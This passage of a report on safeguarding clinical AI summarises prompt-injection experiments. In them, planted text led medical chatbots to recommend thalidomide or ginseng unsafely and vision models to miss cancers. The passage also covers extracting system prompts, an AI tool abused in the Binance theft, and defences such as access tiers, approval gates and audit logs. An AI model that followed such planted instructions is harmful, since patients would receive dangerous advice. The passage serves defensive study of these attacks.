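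Each conversation had six turns, from the first complaint to follow-up advice. At the third turn, the researchers' software added instructions to the patient's request for treatment. In seven scenarios, the added text used details of the patient's situation to make an unsafe recommendation seem reasonable. In the other five, it included invented research or guidelines. An attack succeeded if the model made the unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn.

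Lee and colleagues tested three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They ran each scenario three times per model with the added text and three times without it, making 216 conversations. The attack succeeded in 102 of the 108 conversations with the added text (94.4%). It succeeded every time against the first two models and in 30 of 36 conversations with Claude 3 Haiku. Without the added text, unsafe recommendations were rare, though the paper counts four in one place and one in another.

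The simulated patient asked about safety at the fifth turn, and the unsafe recommendation was still present at the sixth in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations (69%). The comparison is less clear for opioids, because the models also gave mildly inappropriate advice at that point in 10 of 36 conversations without an attack, compared with 18 of 36 with an attack.

The paper's figures by level of harm appear to contain a mistake. Each scenario produced nine attacked conversations, so its own list of scenarios gives different totals from those in its results:

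| Level of harm | Scenarios | Successes in the published results | Successes implied by the list of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3 | 27 of 27 (100%) | 27 of 27 (100%) |
| High | 4 | 42 of 45 (93.3%) | 33 of 36 (91.7%) |
| Extremely high | 5 | 33 of 36 (91.7%) | 42 of 45 (93.3%) |

The six failed attacks support the last column. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide all three times, and that scenario is in the extremely high group. The other three failures involved oxycodone for coughs and flu symptoms, which are in the high group. The published labels for these two groups therefore seem to be swapped. Correcting them leaves the overall result unchanged but raises the success rate for the most dangerous advice slightly above the 91.7% given in the paper's abstract.

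The ginseng results are the most relevant to a realistic adversary. The attack succeeded in all 45 conversations about ginseng alone, and the recommendation lasted until the sixth turn in 41 of them. A company could profit from that advice, and a patient could follow it without a prescription. If a chatbot recommended thalidomide, the patient would still need a doctor and a pharmacist to supply it, and it is hard to see who would gain.

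In October 2025, Lee and colleagues also tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, with the added text in the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. In the other, it began to follow the text but then corrected itself. None of the models recommended thalidomide without the attack. The attack succeeded in 14 of 15 runs, which shows that larger models were also vulnerable, but all the runs used one scenario, and the developers have since released newer models.

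The experiment assumed that the attacker could already change the patient's messages. For the flagship test, Lee and colleagues simulated malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension, that altered the first message of each conversation before the model received it. The added text therefore appeared to be part of the patient's request, whereas the model might treat a line in a referral letter as text to read rather than an instruction to follow.

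An attacker with code in the browser would often have easier ways to do harm. The same code might steal the patient's password or replace the model's answer on the screen. The 94.4% success rate applies after a break-in and does not measure how likely a break-in is. Lee and colleagues argue that similar attacks could work through health records that a model retrieves, but they did not test this.

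### Hidden text in medical images

Medical images offer outsiders a more direct route, since hospitals often receive scans from outside radiologists on a disc or through a shared server. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including scans, photographs of skin and microscope slides. They added instructions to describe the organ as healthy, either in the image or in the text sent with it. Across 594 attacks on four models, the share of cancers that the models missed rose sharply:

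| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint or tiny text that a person could easily overlook worked about as well as large, clear text against GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text was less effective against the Claude models. Clusmann and colleagues also tried instructing the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of each model check the first copy's answer. The ethical instructions reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but neither measure protected the other three models.

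Even without an attack, the best of these models missed about one cancer in six in images that Clusmann and colleagues had chosen as highly suspicious, so a hospital should not have relied on any of them. The harm in practice would also depend on whether a radiologist looked at the image independently.

The paper names cybercriminals, blackmailers, malicious insiders and political actors as possible attackers. Of these, a state that wanted to damage another country's hospitals might have a reason to hide cancers at random. A blackmailer could threaten to do the same, but would have to persuade the hospital that the threat was real, and locking the hospital's files is more convincing.

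*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* found similar weaknesses in surgical tasks. Some attacks made models miss polyps during colonoscopies. Asking a model to reason step by step was an unreliable defence. It raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. A hospital would therefore have to test such a defence on its own model.

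### Tests from 2026

More recent work has moved from the patient's messages to the documents a model retrieves. *MPIB* (2026) is a set of 9,697 medical test cases, with the attack either in the user's message or in a retrieved document. It measures how harmful the answers are as well as whether the attack works. Across 13 models, moderately harmful answers made up a larger share of the failures when the attack came through a document than when it was direct. Such answers may be more likely than severely harmful ones to reach a patient, because a clinician would probably notice a recommendation of thalidomide in pregnancy but might accept a slightly unsuitable dose.

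*The Model Knows Better* (2026) examines systems in which several agents discuss a case before answering. Having several agents may be less of a safeguard than it sounds, because in the systems tested they all read the same record. A passage planted there reaches every agent, much as a forged laboratory report could mislead every doctor at a meeting. One test used 591 questions from the American medical licensing exam and ended each patient's record with an added passage that argued for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Another used 582 cases from *MPIB* with unsafe recommendations in the retrieved documents.

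The study compares its own defence with several others. Some of these remove the suspicious passage, while others flag the whole record and the system gives no answer. Flagging the whole record prevents bad advice, but an attacker could disrupt a hospital by planting obvious instructions in many documents, so that the assistant stopped working for those patients. A patient could also cause this by accident, for example by uploading a newspaper article about prompt injection.

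*The Model Knows Better* uses two models whose weights anyone can download, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Its results are relevant to hospitals that run a model on their own servers, as Saint-Luc does, but may not apply to the newest commercial models. A hospital choosing one of those would need to test it on documents like the ones it receives.

### Real incidents and the Binance theft

All of this evidence about clinical models comes from experiments, and none of it documents a criminal who planted text in a referral or upload to attack a hospital's model. As with the poisoning of training data, this absence is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a hospital could easily mistake a successful attack for an ordinary model error.

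A theft from another industry shows how an organisation's own AI tool can help criminals who are already inside. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's incident report:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | An engineer downloaded a compromised programming tool. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues. |
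| September | A fake recruiter contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a job. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malicious software. |
| 20 October | The attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of systems used by two other developers. |
| 29 October | The attackers used stolen credentials to run a script that took funds from the company's online wallets. |

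According to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026), the AI tool was a "springboard" to a credential for deploying software on the company's systems. The attackers later used a software deployment to carry out the theft. Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. North Korea denies it.

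The attackers used the AI tool late in the attack, after they had spent months deceiving employees and had taken control of an engineer's computer. The theft is evidence that a tool with access to other systems can help an intruder get from one employee's computer to something more valuable. Neither news account describes prompt injection, so the theft does not support the claim that planted text works.

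A similar intruder at a hospital might take over a doctor's computer and find an assistant already signed in. If the assistant followed the doctor's permissions, the intruder could search charts faster but could not open any that were closed to the doctor. An agent with its own, wider permissions might let the intruder reach records, accounts or software that the doctor could not use, and the intruder could type the request directly instead of hiding it in a document.

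### Cheaper break-ins

AI is also making it easier to break into networks by ordinary routes. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, describes attacks on the institute's hardest simulated company network. The network, Zero Energy, had stronger security than the institute's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April of that year.

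Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. But the conditions favoured GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A criminal using the public version would face the safeguards and perhaps a security team. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience.

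Cheaper break-ins make planted text a less attractive way to attack a clinical model, because a criminal who can break into the network for the price of a few meals has little reason to write convincing referral letters. But cheaper break-ins could also let more criminals into the network, where they would find an agent with wide access worth using. A hospital that gives an agent access to every chart should therefore plan for an intruder who controls an authorised user's computer.

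## Limits on access and on what the model may do

A hospital can limit in advance the data a clinical model reads, the actions it takes and the answers it gives. Limits on data are usually the strongest, because ordinary software enforces them whatever the user types. Software can also enforce limits on actions, but these don't stop a user who only wants to read data. Limits on answers are the weakest, because a model has to judge the wording of a request, which the user can change.

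### One request against each control

Goh and colleagues give a request to list every patient with HIV as an example of an attack, but the same request can be legitimate. A nurse at an HIV clinic may need that list to invite patients for blood tests, so the wording alone does not show whether the hospital should allow the request.

Suppose a nurse on an orthopaedic ward, who has no such task, asks for the list. The assistant can search the whole hospital, and every control but one has failed:

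| The one control that still works | What the nurse gets |
|---|---|
| Role-based access: the nurse's job decides which charts the login opens | The HIV patients among the charts open to ward nurses, which may be most of them |
| Least privilege: the assistant has only the tools its task needs | No list, if the task needs no search across patients |
| One chart at a time | At most, whether the patient on the screen has HIV |
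| Read-only access | The full list, although the model cannot change any chart |
| A fixed list of drugs | The full list, because the request involves no prescription |
| Human approval of changes | The full list, because nothing changes |
| A filter on the user's message | No list if the filter catches the wording, otherwise the full list |
| The model's own refusal | No list, unless the nurse gives a convincing reason |
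| A safety reminder in the model's instructions | A refusal somewhat more often than without the reminder |

Goh and colleagues recommend several independent layers, so that the failure of one does not expose the whole system. But controls that rely on wording may not be independent of one another. Suppose a filter, the model's refusals and a second model that checks the answer each let through 20% of improper requests. If their failures are unrelated, only 0.8% get past all three (0.2³). If the same plausible stories work on all three, the figure is 20%. Limiting access to one chart at a time would fail for a different reason, such as a programming error, so adding that limit to a filter helps more than adding a second filter.

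### Role-based access and least privilege

Under role-based access control, a hospital assigns permissions to roles and roles to people. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis, describes how this works in DIPS, the EHR that most of Norway's hospital regions use. Each user has one or more roles, and each role comes with profiles that specify departments, document types and tasks. When a secretary in the surgical department tries to open a psychiatric note, the software checks whether any of the secretary's profiles covers that department and document type.

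Least privilege means that each person and program should have only the access their task requires. A clinical model needs one such limit for the user and another for the model, and it should have access only to what both allow. A doctor may be able to open 50,000 charts, but an assistant that drafts discharge letters needs only the chart of the patient being discharged. The access token at Saint-Luc in Brussels combines the two limits in this way.

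These limits are strong only if software outside the model enforces them. A hospital could instead let the model's account open every chart and instruct the model to show users only what they may see. This would look the same in ordinary use, but a user who persuaded the model to ignore its instructions could see any chart.

Memory of earlier conversations can also undermine a one-chart limit, because a chatbot that remembers a conversation about another patient can reveal what was in that patient's chart without access to it. Goh and colleagues recommend keeping each signed-in user's memory separate. For a staff assistant, a hospital would need to separate memory by patient as well, because one doctor sees many patients.

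The main drawback of limiting an assistant to one chart at a time is that some legitimate work requires many charts. Infection control staff look for clusters of cases, and the HIV clinic has to know which patients to invite. A hospital can give the few people who do this work a separate search tool and leave it out of everyone else's assistant.

A one-chart limit does not stop an employee from opening a neighbour's chart and asking the model for a summary. The hospital could prevent that by closing the chart to everyone not involved in the neighbour's care, but it would have to know in advance who will be involved.

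### Why hospitals grant wide access

Healthcare systems normally grant access in case of doubt, whereas railway signals, nuclear plants and banks deny it. Hystad notes this difference, citing the Norwegian researcher Lillian Rostad. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that care is often unpredictable and hard to fit to strict rules, and that in a crisis the availability of information comes before privacy.

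A patient who arrives with stomach pain may see a surgeon, turn out to have a heart problem and be in intensive care by midnight. No administrator could have listed the right staff that morning. If the cardiologist cannot open the chart, the patient could die within the hour, whereas unnecessary access usually does less harm, and the hospital may be able to deal with it later. Hospitals therefore tend to give whole professions access to most charts.

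Norway has tried to be stricter. *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, a Norwegian guide, warns that an employee's role in the organisation is not enough to justify access. The national standard for EHRs bases access on decisions about a patient's care. In an example Hystad quotes from the standard, a surgeon decides that a patient should return for a check-up in a year. A year later, that decision gives the doctor doing the check-up access to the chart. A doctor without such a decision needs an exception to get access.

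The best-known exception is break-the-glass, named after the glass over a fire alarm. It gives a user immediate emergency access to a restricted record, but the user must state a reason and the access is reviewed later. The user may also have to re-enter a password, and the access may cover only part of the chart or expire after a set time. According to the American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, HIPAA does not specifically require hospitals to put this barrier on the charts of all their employees. Norway's guide requires the organisation to follow up each emergency use as a departure from normal rules.

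### Norwegian hospitals where exceptions became routine

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital system that relied heavily on exceptions. It found that the exceptions were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. The logs were also too large to check for misuse, and many of the reasons recorded in them came from a fixed menu or were uninformative.

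Later figures from other Norwegian data agree. The systems had two kinds of exception: break-the-glass for emergencies, and a general one for legitimate needs that the access rules had not foreseen. Hystad reports Rostad's 2009 figures for eight hospitals in central Norway and adds new ones from Sørlandet Hospital in the south:

| | Eight hospitals in central Norway | Sørlandet Hospital |
|---|---|---|
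| Period | One month | August and September 2013 |
| General exceptions | 54,096 | 33,397 |
| Emergency exceptions | 67 | 180 |

In central Norway, the general exceptions made up 17% of all record openings. At Rikshospitalet in Oslo, they accounted for about 15% of all documents that staff opened. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites Norwegian research in which about 45% of users had authorised their own access, reaching about half of 100,000 patients' records. These findings make it unlikely that Rostad and Edsberg had found one badly configured hospital, although they are not strict replications because the hospitals used different software and the researchers counted different things.

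Sørlandet's figures also show why people used exceptions:

| Reason selected | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
| Enquiry from a clinician treating the patient | 6,733 | 20% |
| Finishing work after a visit | 4,844 | 14% |
| Documents for authorities, courts or insurers | 4,375 | 13% |
| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
| Emergency | 180 | 0.5% |
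| All other reasons | 4,323 | 13% |

Most of these exceptions were for office work. Secretaries averaged about 20 each over the two months, compared with about eight for senior doctors, and accounted for roughly a third of the total. If secretaries have to declare an exception every time a patient telephones, the rules do not cover part of their job.

The stated reasons may not all be true. Users at Sørlandet complained that the menu lacked suitable options and that people could choose the wrong one. At Rikshospitalet, a third of the most frequent users of exceptions did not consciously choose a reason. Some of the access recorded as quality assurance at Sørlandet may therefore have had other purposes, possibly including snooping.

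### What happens when tiers are too tight

An access tier is a level of permission, tied to a user's role, that determines which data the user and the model may access and which actions they may take. The Norwegian figures are a reason not to make tiers much narrower than people's work requires.

Frequent exceptions make real misuse harder to find. If a reviewer at Sørlandet had spent two minutes on each exception, all 33,577 would have taken about 1,100 hours, or three to four people working full time for the two months. The 180 emergencies would have taken six hours. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* reports a simulation in which auditing every exception at a large hospital was also unfeasible, and predicts that basing access on decisions about care instead of roles would help. Sørlandet had made that switch in 2012, the year before the figures above. The switch may have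 helped, but Hystad gives no earlier count for comparison, and exceptions were still frequent.

Staff also object to strict limits on access. At Sørlandet, users found the exceptions cumbersome, and some said that using them felt like doing something illegal. The hospital gave people wider access than it had wanted, partly to reduce the number of exceptions.

A hospital could repeat this mistake with an assistant. If a ward secretary's assistant cannot read the letters the secretary has to answer, the secretary will ask for an exception each time, borrow a colleague's login or paste the letters into a public chatbot. Rostad and Edsberg suggest using the informative reasons in the log to learn what access people need. If a hospital found thousands of exceptions for insurers' letters, it could give the secretaries who handle those letters access to the relevant documents, and their exceptions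 would disappear from the log.

An assistant also lets a user learn more from each exception. Access through an exception in DIPS lasts a day unless the user changes it. Someone who opens a chart to check one blood test would ordinarily read one page, but with an assistant could get a summary of the patient's whole history. The assistant should therefore read only the part of the chart that the exception covers. The user should write the reason for access, because a model can produce a convincing one for anybody.

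### A warning screen in Porto

A tightly restricted access tier can still be useful if the barrier makes people stop and think. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues studied such a barrier at São João Hospital in Porto, Portugal, in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*. Portuguese law allows only a defined group of health professionals to see genetic information. From May 2009, anyone outside the group who tried to open a genetic report saw a warning about the law and the possible consequences, and had to give a reason to continue.

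By the end of 2012, people outside the group had made 5,608 attempts to open these reports, 91% of all attempts. Nothing had stopped them before the warning, but now they turned back in 2,537 cases (45%) and went ahead in the other 3,071 (55%).

Some of those who turned back were probably curious and thought better of it, but the log does not show how many. The behaviour of the most active users suggests other explanations. One of them went ahead 131 times, always selecting the statement that they belonged or should belong to the authorised group, and turned back 128 times, which does not look like simple curiosity. In 93% of all the cases where people turned back, they closed the window instead of pressing the decline button. Ferreira and colleagues wonder whether some users thought the screen was a mistake and restarted the browser. Others may have needed the report and treated the patient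 without it.

The typed reasons also suggest that the list was too short. In 525 of the 1,008 reasons, users wrote that they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test. Doctors who must break the glass to read results they ordered themselves learn to treat the warning as a formality. Unauthorised users opened about 47 reports a month before the warning was introduced and 70 a month afterwards, but the number of available reports had nearly tripled.

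### Limits on what the model can do

Limits on what a model may do matter most when it can place an order, change a chart or send a message. The simplest limit is to give the model read-only access, so that nobody can use it to delete an allergy from a chart.

If the model has to act, the hospital can put a gate between the model and the other software. In the design Goh and colleagues describe, the model produces a request, such as to update a medication list, and separate software checks whether that action is within the model's permitted scope. If it is not, the software blocks the request before it reaches the EHR. The check does not depend on why the model made the request, so it works equally well against a jailbreak, a planted instruction and an ordinary mistake.

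The gate can also check the content of an action. For example, a renewal service might allow only drugs on a fixed list, at the patient's current dose. Such a list can include a drug it shouldn't, as Utah's does with butalbital, but it is still more dependable than instructing the model to be careful with sedatives.

Sending information is a separate action from reading it, although hospitals may treat the two as one. An agent that replies to a fake referral, for example, could send data out of the hospital without changing any chart. A careful hospital would therefore set separate permissions for reading, writing and sending, and might let the agent draft replies that only a clerk can send.

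Goh and colleagues want a clinician or administrator to approve each high-impact action, such as changing a clinical record or making a referral. They call this the most critical layer. It is the most flexible one, because a person can notice a problem that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. The evidence on how well people notice such problems is mixed.

### How often clinicians catch errors

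*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* comes closest to measuring this in daily practice. It covers 16 primary care clinics in Kenya whose EHR included a language model that advised clinicians on their notes. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found that the model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of them (7.8%). Sixty-seven of these recommendations appeared in the final documentation, and clinicians kept out the other 48 (42%). Clinicians left their documentation unchanged in 62% of encounters.

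Clinicians can also err by rejecting good advice. A reviewer who rejected all of a model's advice would catch every attack, but would also make the model useless. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial, examined 1,000 cases in which a model raised a red alert, flagging something in the clinician's documentation as incorrect or harmful. An expert panel rated 918 of the model's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their decisions justified in only 284 cases.

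Careful editing can work much better. *For the record*, a review of tools that draft notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The improvement may not carry over to language models, because their mistakes tend to read smoothly, while speech recognition often produces a wrong word that is obvious in context. The paper also warns that omissions are hard to spot.

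Clinicians make many corrections to drafts by language models. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they often changed names, doses and details of tests, where errors can harm a patient. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots almost always needed to edit the model's replies to patients before sending them. Edit counts include only the errors that clinicians noticed, so the Kenyan study, whose panel also looked for missed errors, is more informative.

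None of these studies involved an adversary. Some of a model's accidental errors are absurd and therefore easy to catch. Someone manipulating a draft can choose an error that looks reasonable, such as a slightly high dose, or leave out a fact whose absence the reader will not notice. Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of these errors than the 42% caught in Kenya.

Human approval also takes time. In the simulations in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor with 30 drafts a day would need two and a quarter hours, and a hospital that bought the tool to save time is unlikely to allow that much. The hospital could instead require approval only for the few actions that could seriously harm someone, and show the reviewer the exact change, such as a dose going from 10 to 30 milligrams, beside the old entry. Approval also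 works better when the reviewer is not the person who made the request, because a doctor who asks an assistant to exaggerate a patient's back pain will readily sign the letter.

### Refusals and filters

Limiting the data a chatbot can access and the actions it can take cannot prevent it from giving dangerous advice, because it may not need to read a chart or place an order to do so. When a patient asks how to perform a procedure on a child at home, the only controls that can prevent a dangerous answer are those on what the chatbot says, so hospitals need these controls even though they are weak.

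Goh and colleagues recommend screening each message for known attack patterns before it reaches the model. This catches people who copy a well-known jailbreak but is less effective against a new one, and they note that replacing a few letters with similar-looking characters may be enough to get past a model's safeguards. Stricter screening catches more attacks but also affects more honest users, as with the classifiers in *MultiTurnPSB* that flagged many harmless questions and Claude Fable 5's refusals to discuss rare diseases.

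A hospital usually sets such limits partly through the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The hospital should assume that users can read these instructions. Goh and colleagues cite a test on ten models in which an attack over several turns raised the average success rate of extracting them from 17.7% to 86.2%. The instructions should therefore contain no passwords or patient data. Users who have read them also know which rules to work around, which is another reason not to rely on the instructions to protect a chart.

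### The safety-reminder study

Adding a reminder to the instructions takes little effort, and a large study has now tested how much it helps. A team led by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York published the study in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the experiment. The team gave 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, clinical cases containing an unsafe instruction. Each model had to choose between potentially harmful and safe actions. In some runs, the model also received a short reminder to verify or escalate a request that conflicted with safety.

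The team made 501 of the 601 cases by varying 50 templates and based the other 100 on MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records. The models produced more than 10 million answers across different wordings, reminders and repeated runs. The reminders reduced the share of harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

Adding a reminder of a sentence or two prevented about 39% of the harmful choices, which is a useful gain. But the models still made a harmful choice about one time in ten, so a reminder should not be the only safeguard against a dangerous order.

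The models were also not fully consistent. When the team ran the same case ten times, the answer stayed in the same category in 80.4% of these groups of ten, but in the rest it varied, sometimes between safe and potentially harmful. A hospital that tests a dangerous request once and gets a safe answer therefore cannot be sure of getting one next time. An adversary would usually gain nothing by repeating the same request, though trying takes little effort.

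The study tested obedience to unsafe instructions, which is close to a user with apparent authority giving a model a bad order. It did not test requests for private records, so the figures do not show how a reminder would affect the request for HIV patients. The test was multiple-choice, and the paper describes the work as a proof of concept that does not estimate risk in real hospitals. Anyone who adopts a reminder would also need to check that it does not make the model question sound orders, since needless warnings could add to alert fatigue.

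An earlier Mount Sinai study tested a similar idea on a different problem, false medical details in users' questions. According to *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a simple built-in warning made chatbots less likely to repeat and elaborate on those details. Such a warning could help when patients misremember a fact as well as when they invent one.

### Answers that depend on a verified role

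Many refusals are a problem only because the model has no information about who is asking. A toxicologist who treats overdoses needs to know how much of a painkiller is fatal, and a patient in distress should get a different response to the same question. With verified roles, the hospital's login system sends the user's job to the software, which gives the model different instructions for each tier of user.

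The system has to take the user's role from the login. If the model accepts a typed claim instead, anyone can pass as a toxicologist, as some users of public chatbots have done with other medical jobs. A safer design keeps two sets of instructions, and ordinary software uses the login to choose between them before the model reads the message. A patient who claims to be a toxicologist would then still be talking to a model with the patient's instructions.

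The benefit could be considerable. Honest specialists would have less reason to reword questions or use a personal phone, and the hospital could keep stricter limits for patients without obstructing its staff. Researchers do not seem to have measured this benefit in a hospital, so its size is uncertain.

The main risk is that a login doesn't prove the account holder is the one typing. *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use* notes that people frequently share passwords with friends, relatives and co-workers. A patient who is also a nurse might have a teenager at home who knows the password. After the BayCare case, which also involved another person's login, HHS warned that unrestricted access can create "an attractive target for a malicious insider."

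Small tiers limit this risk. Suppose 1% of a hospital's logins are shared or stolen each year. If all 5,000 clinicians can get the toxicologist's answers, about 50 compromised logins a year will give access to them. If only the hospital's five toxicologists can, the expected number is one every 20 years. But a tier that small may exclude the emergency doctor who admits an overdose patient at night. That doctor would then need an exception, as the doctors in Porto did.

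Requiring a second proof of identity before the model gives a sensitive answer would stop most people using a toxicologist's stolen password, but not a colleague whom the toxicologist helps to sign in. It also wouldn't stop a real toxicologist who has a bad reason for asking, because it verifies who they are, not why they are asking.

The harm an impostor can do depends on what the tier unlocks. Toxic doses are in reference books, so an impostor who gets one from the model gains little. But the impostor may have no other way to get patients' records or drug orders. A hospital can therefore be fairly generous with the medical knowledge it gives to verified staff, while still limiting users to the charts of patients in their care and requiring the prescriber's own signature on each prescription.

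## Logging and audit

A login does not show why someone wants information, so hospitals try to find out afterwards. Their software logs what people do, and an audit is a review of those logs to find and follow up improper use. An audit cannot prevent the first improper look at a chart, but it can prevent later ones, and staff who expect an audit may decide not to look at all.

### What a log should contain

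Suppose a patient complains that her neighbour, who works at the hospital, knows about her miscarriage. The neighbour used the hospital's assistant and says she only checked the date of an appointment. An investigator would need these entries to test her account:

| Log entry | What the investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| User | Which employee signed in, and in what role |
| Patient | Whose chart the assistant opened |
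| Prompt | Whether the neighbour asked about an appointment or a pregnancy |
| Records retrieved | Which notes the model read, and whether any contained planted instructions |
| Output | What appeared on the neighbour's screen |
| Action taken | Whether the model changed, ordered or sent anything, and who approved it |
| Person behind an agent | Who asked for the work, if an agent opened the chart under its own account |

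The hardest part of auditing an agent is connecting its actions to a person. Suppose a clerk asks a referral agent to follow up on a patient's missing tests. The agent opens the chart and hands part of the job to a scheduling agent, which opens the chart again and writes to another clinic. If both agents use their own accounts, the EHR log has three entries, none of which names the clerk. The software can avoid this by numbering the request at the start and logging that number and the clerk's identity with every step. If an event such as a new test result starts the agent, the log should record the event and the employee responsible for the agent.

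In its 2024 investigations, the HHS Office for Civil Rights found shared accounts with administrator privileges, which an attacker could use to get around access controls. An agent account that serves a whole department carries a similar risk, because it can open many charts and a log entry under its name could trace back to anyone who works there.

The person named in a log may not be to blame, even if the name is correct. If someone plants text in a referral letter that makes an agent send out another patient's data, the log will name the clerk who started the task, although the clerk did nothing wrong. The investigator would need the letter, so the log has to record which documents the model read.

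### What ordinary EHR logs miss

An ordinary EHR log records the viewer, the action, the time and the patient record, according to Huilgol, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2022) in *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*. An auditor can use it to list everyone who opened a patient's chart, but can tell only roughly what they did there. Huilgol and colleagues note that the log can overstate the time a doctor spends on a chart if the doctor walks away with it open, and understate it if the doctor has several windows open.

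An assistant makes the log harder to interpret because the user may not see everything the model is given. At Saint-Luc in Brussels, the software can give the model up to 20 documents for one question. A log of retrieved documents would suggest that the clinician had read all 20, even though they may have seen only a two-sentence answer. A log of opened charts might not show that those two sentences came from a psychiatric note. The hospital therefore needs to record both the documents retrieved for the model and the answer displayed to the clinician.

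Logs also tend to lack context. Hoang (2026), in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, lists details that could help reviewers but that studies of misuse seldom include, such as the user's role, the days since the patient's discharge, and whether the user works for the organisation that holds the record.

### Why prompt logs are sensitive

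A log with all these entries is also a second copy of the most private parts of many charts. A prompt alone can reveal private information, for example if a doctor asks whether a named patient's HIV treatment is working. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which instructions planted in web pages got agents to reveal users' earlier conversations. A hospital should therefore keep its prompt log where the clinical model cannot read it.

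Reviewers could misuse the log too, since anyone who can search every prompt can search for a neighbour's name. To limit this, monitoring software could use only the identities of the user and patient and the list of retrieved records. Reviewers would then open the text of a conversation only after a flag or a complaint, and the software would log that access as well.

Prompts also show what clinicians did not know. A junior doctor who expects a manager to read every question may ask a public chatbot instead. Staff would have less reason to do this if the hospital promised to use prompts only to investigate privacy and safety problems, and kept that promise.

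Deleting prompts early would leave less for a thief to steal, but an investigation may not start until much later. The Nottingham trust began its investigation about a year and a half after the attacks. If staff had used an assistant to look up the victims in the days after the attacks, and the trust had deleted prompts after 90 days, investigators would not have had those prompts.

### HIPAA's requirements

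The audit controls standard in HIPAA's Security Rule requires organisations to record and examine activity. A separate provision requires them to review the records regularly, including audit logs, access reports and security incident tracking reports, so a hospital that logs everything but never reviews the logs breaks the rule. The rule is more than 20 years old and does not specify whether logs must include prompts.

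The HHS Office for Civil Rights listed both requirements among the areas that needed improvement in 2024. Some organisations reviewed their logs irregularly, only after an incident, or never, but the office does not say how many fell into each group.

In 2024, twelve breach investigations ended in settlements or penalties, and in four of them the office cited a failure to review activity. In one of the four, Gulf Coast Pain Management Consultants received a penalty of $1.19 million after a former contractor entered its medical record system three times and accessed the information of about 34,310 people. The company had no procedures for regularly reviewing activity or for ending former workers' access. The other three cases involved attacks by outsiders, so the 2024 cases are little evidence of how the office treats a hospital that fails to look for snooping by current staff.

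HHS proposed a major revision of the Security Rule in January 2025, but it is not final. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government now classes the revision as a "long-term action". The previous target was May 2026. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on the proposal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) complains that the proposal requires passwords to follow the recommendations of authoritative sources without naming those sources. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule update delayed until 2027* notes that the existing rule remains fully enforceable until HHS finishes the revision.

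### Why most alarms are false

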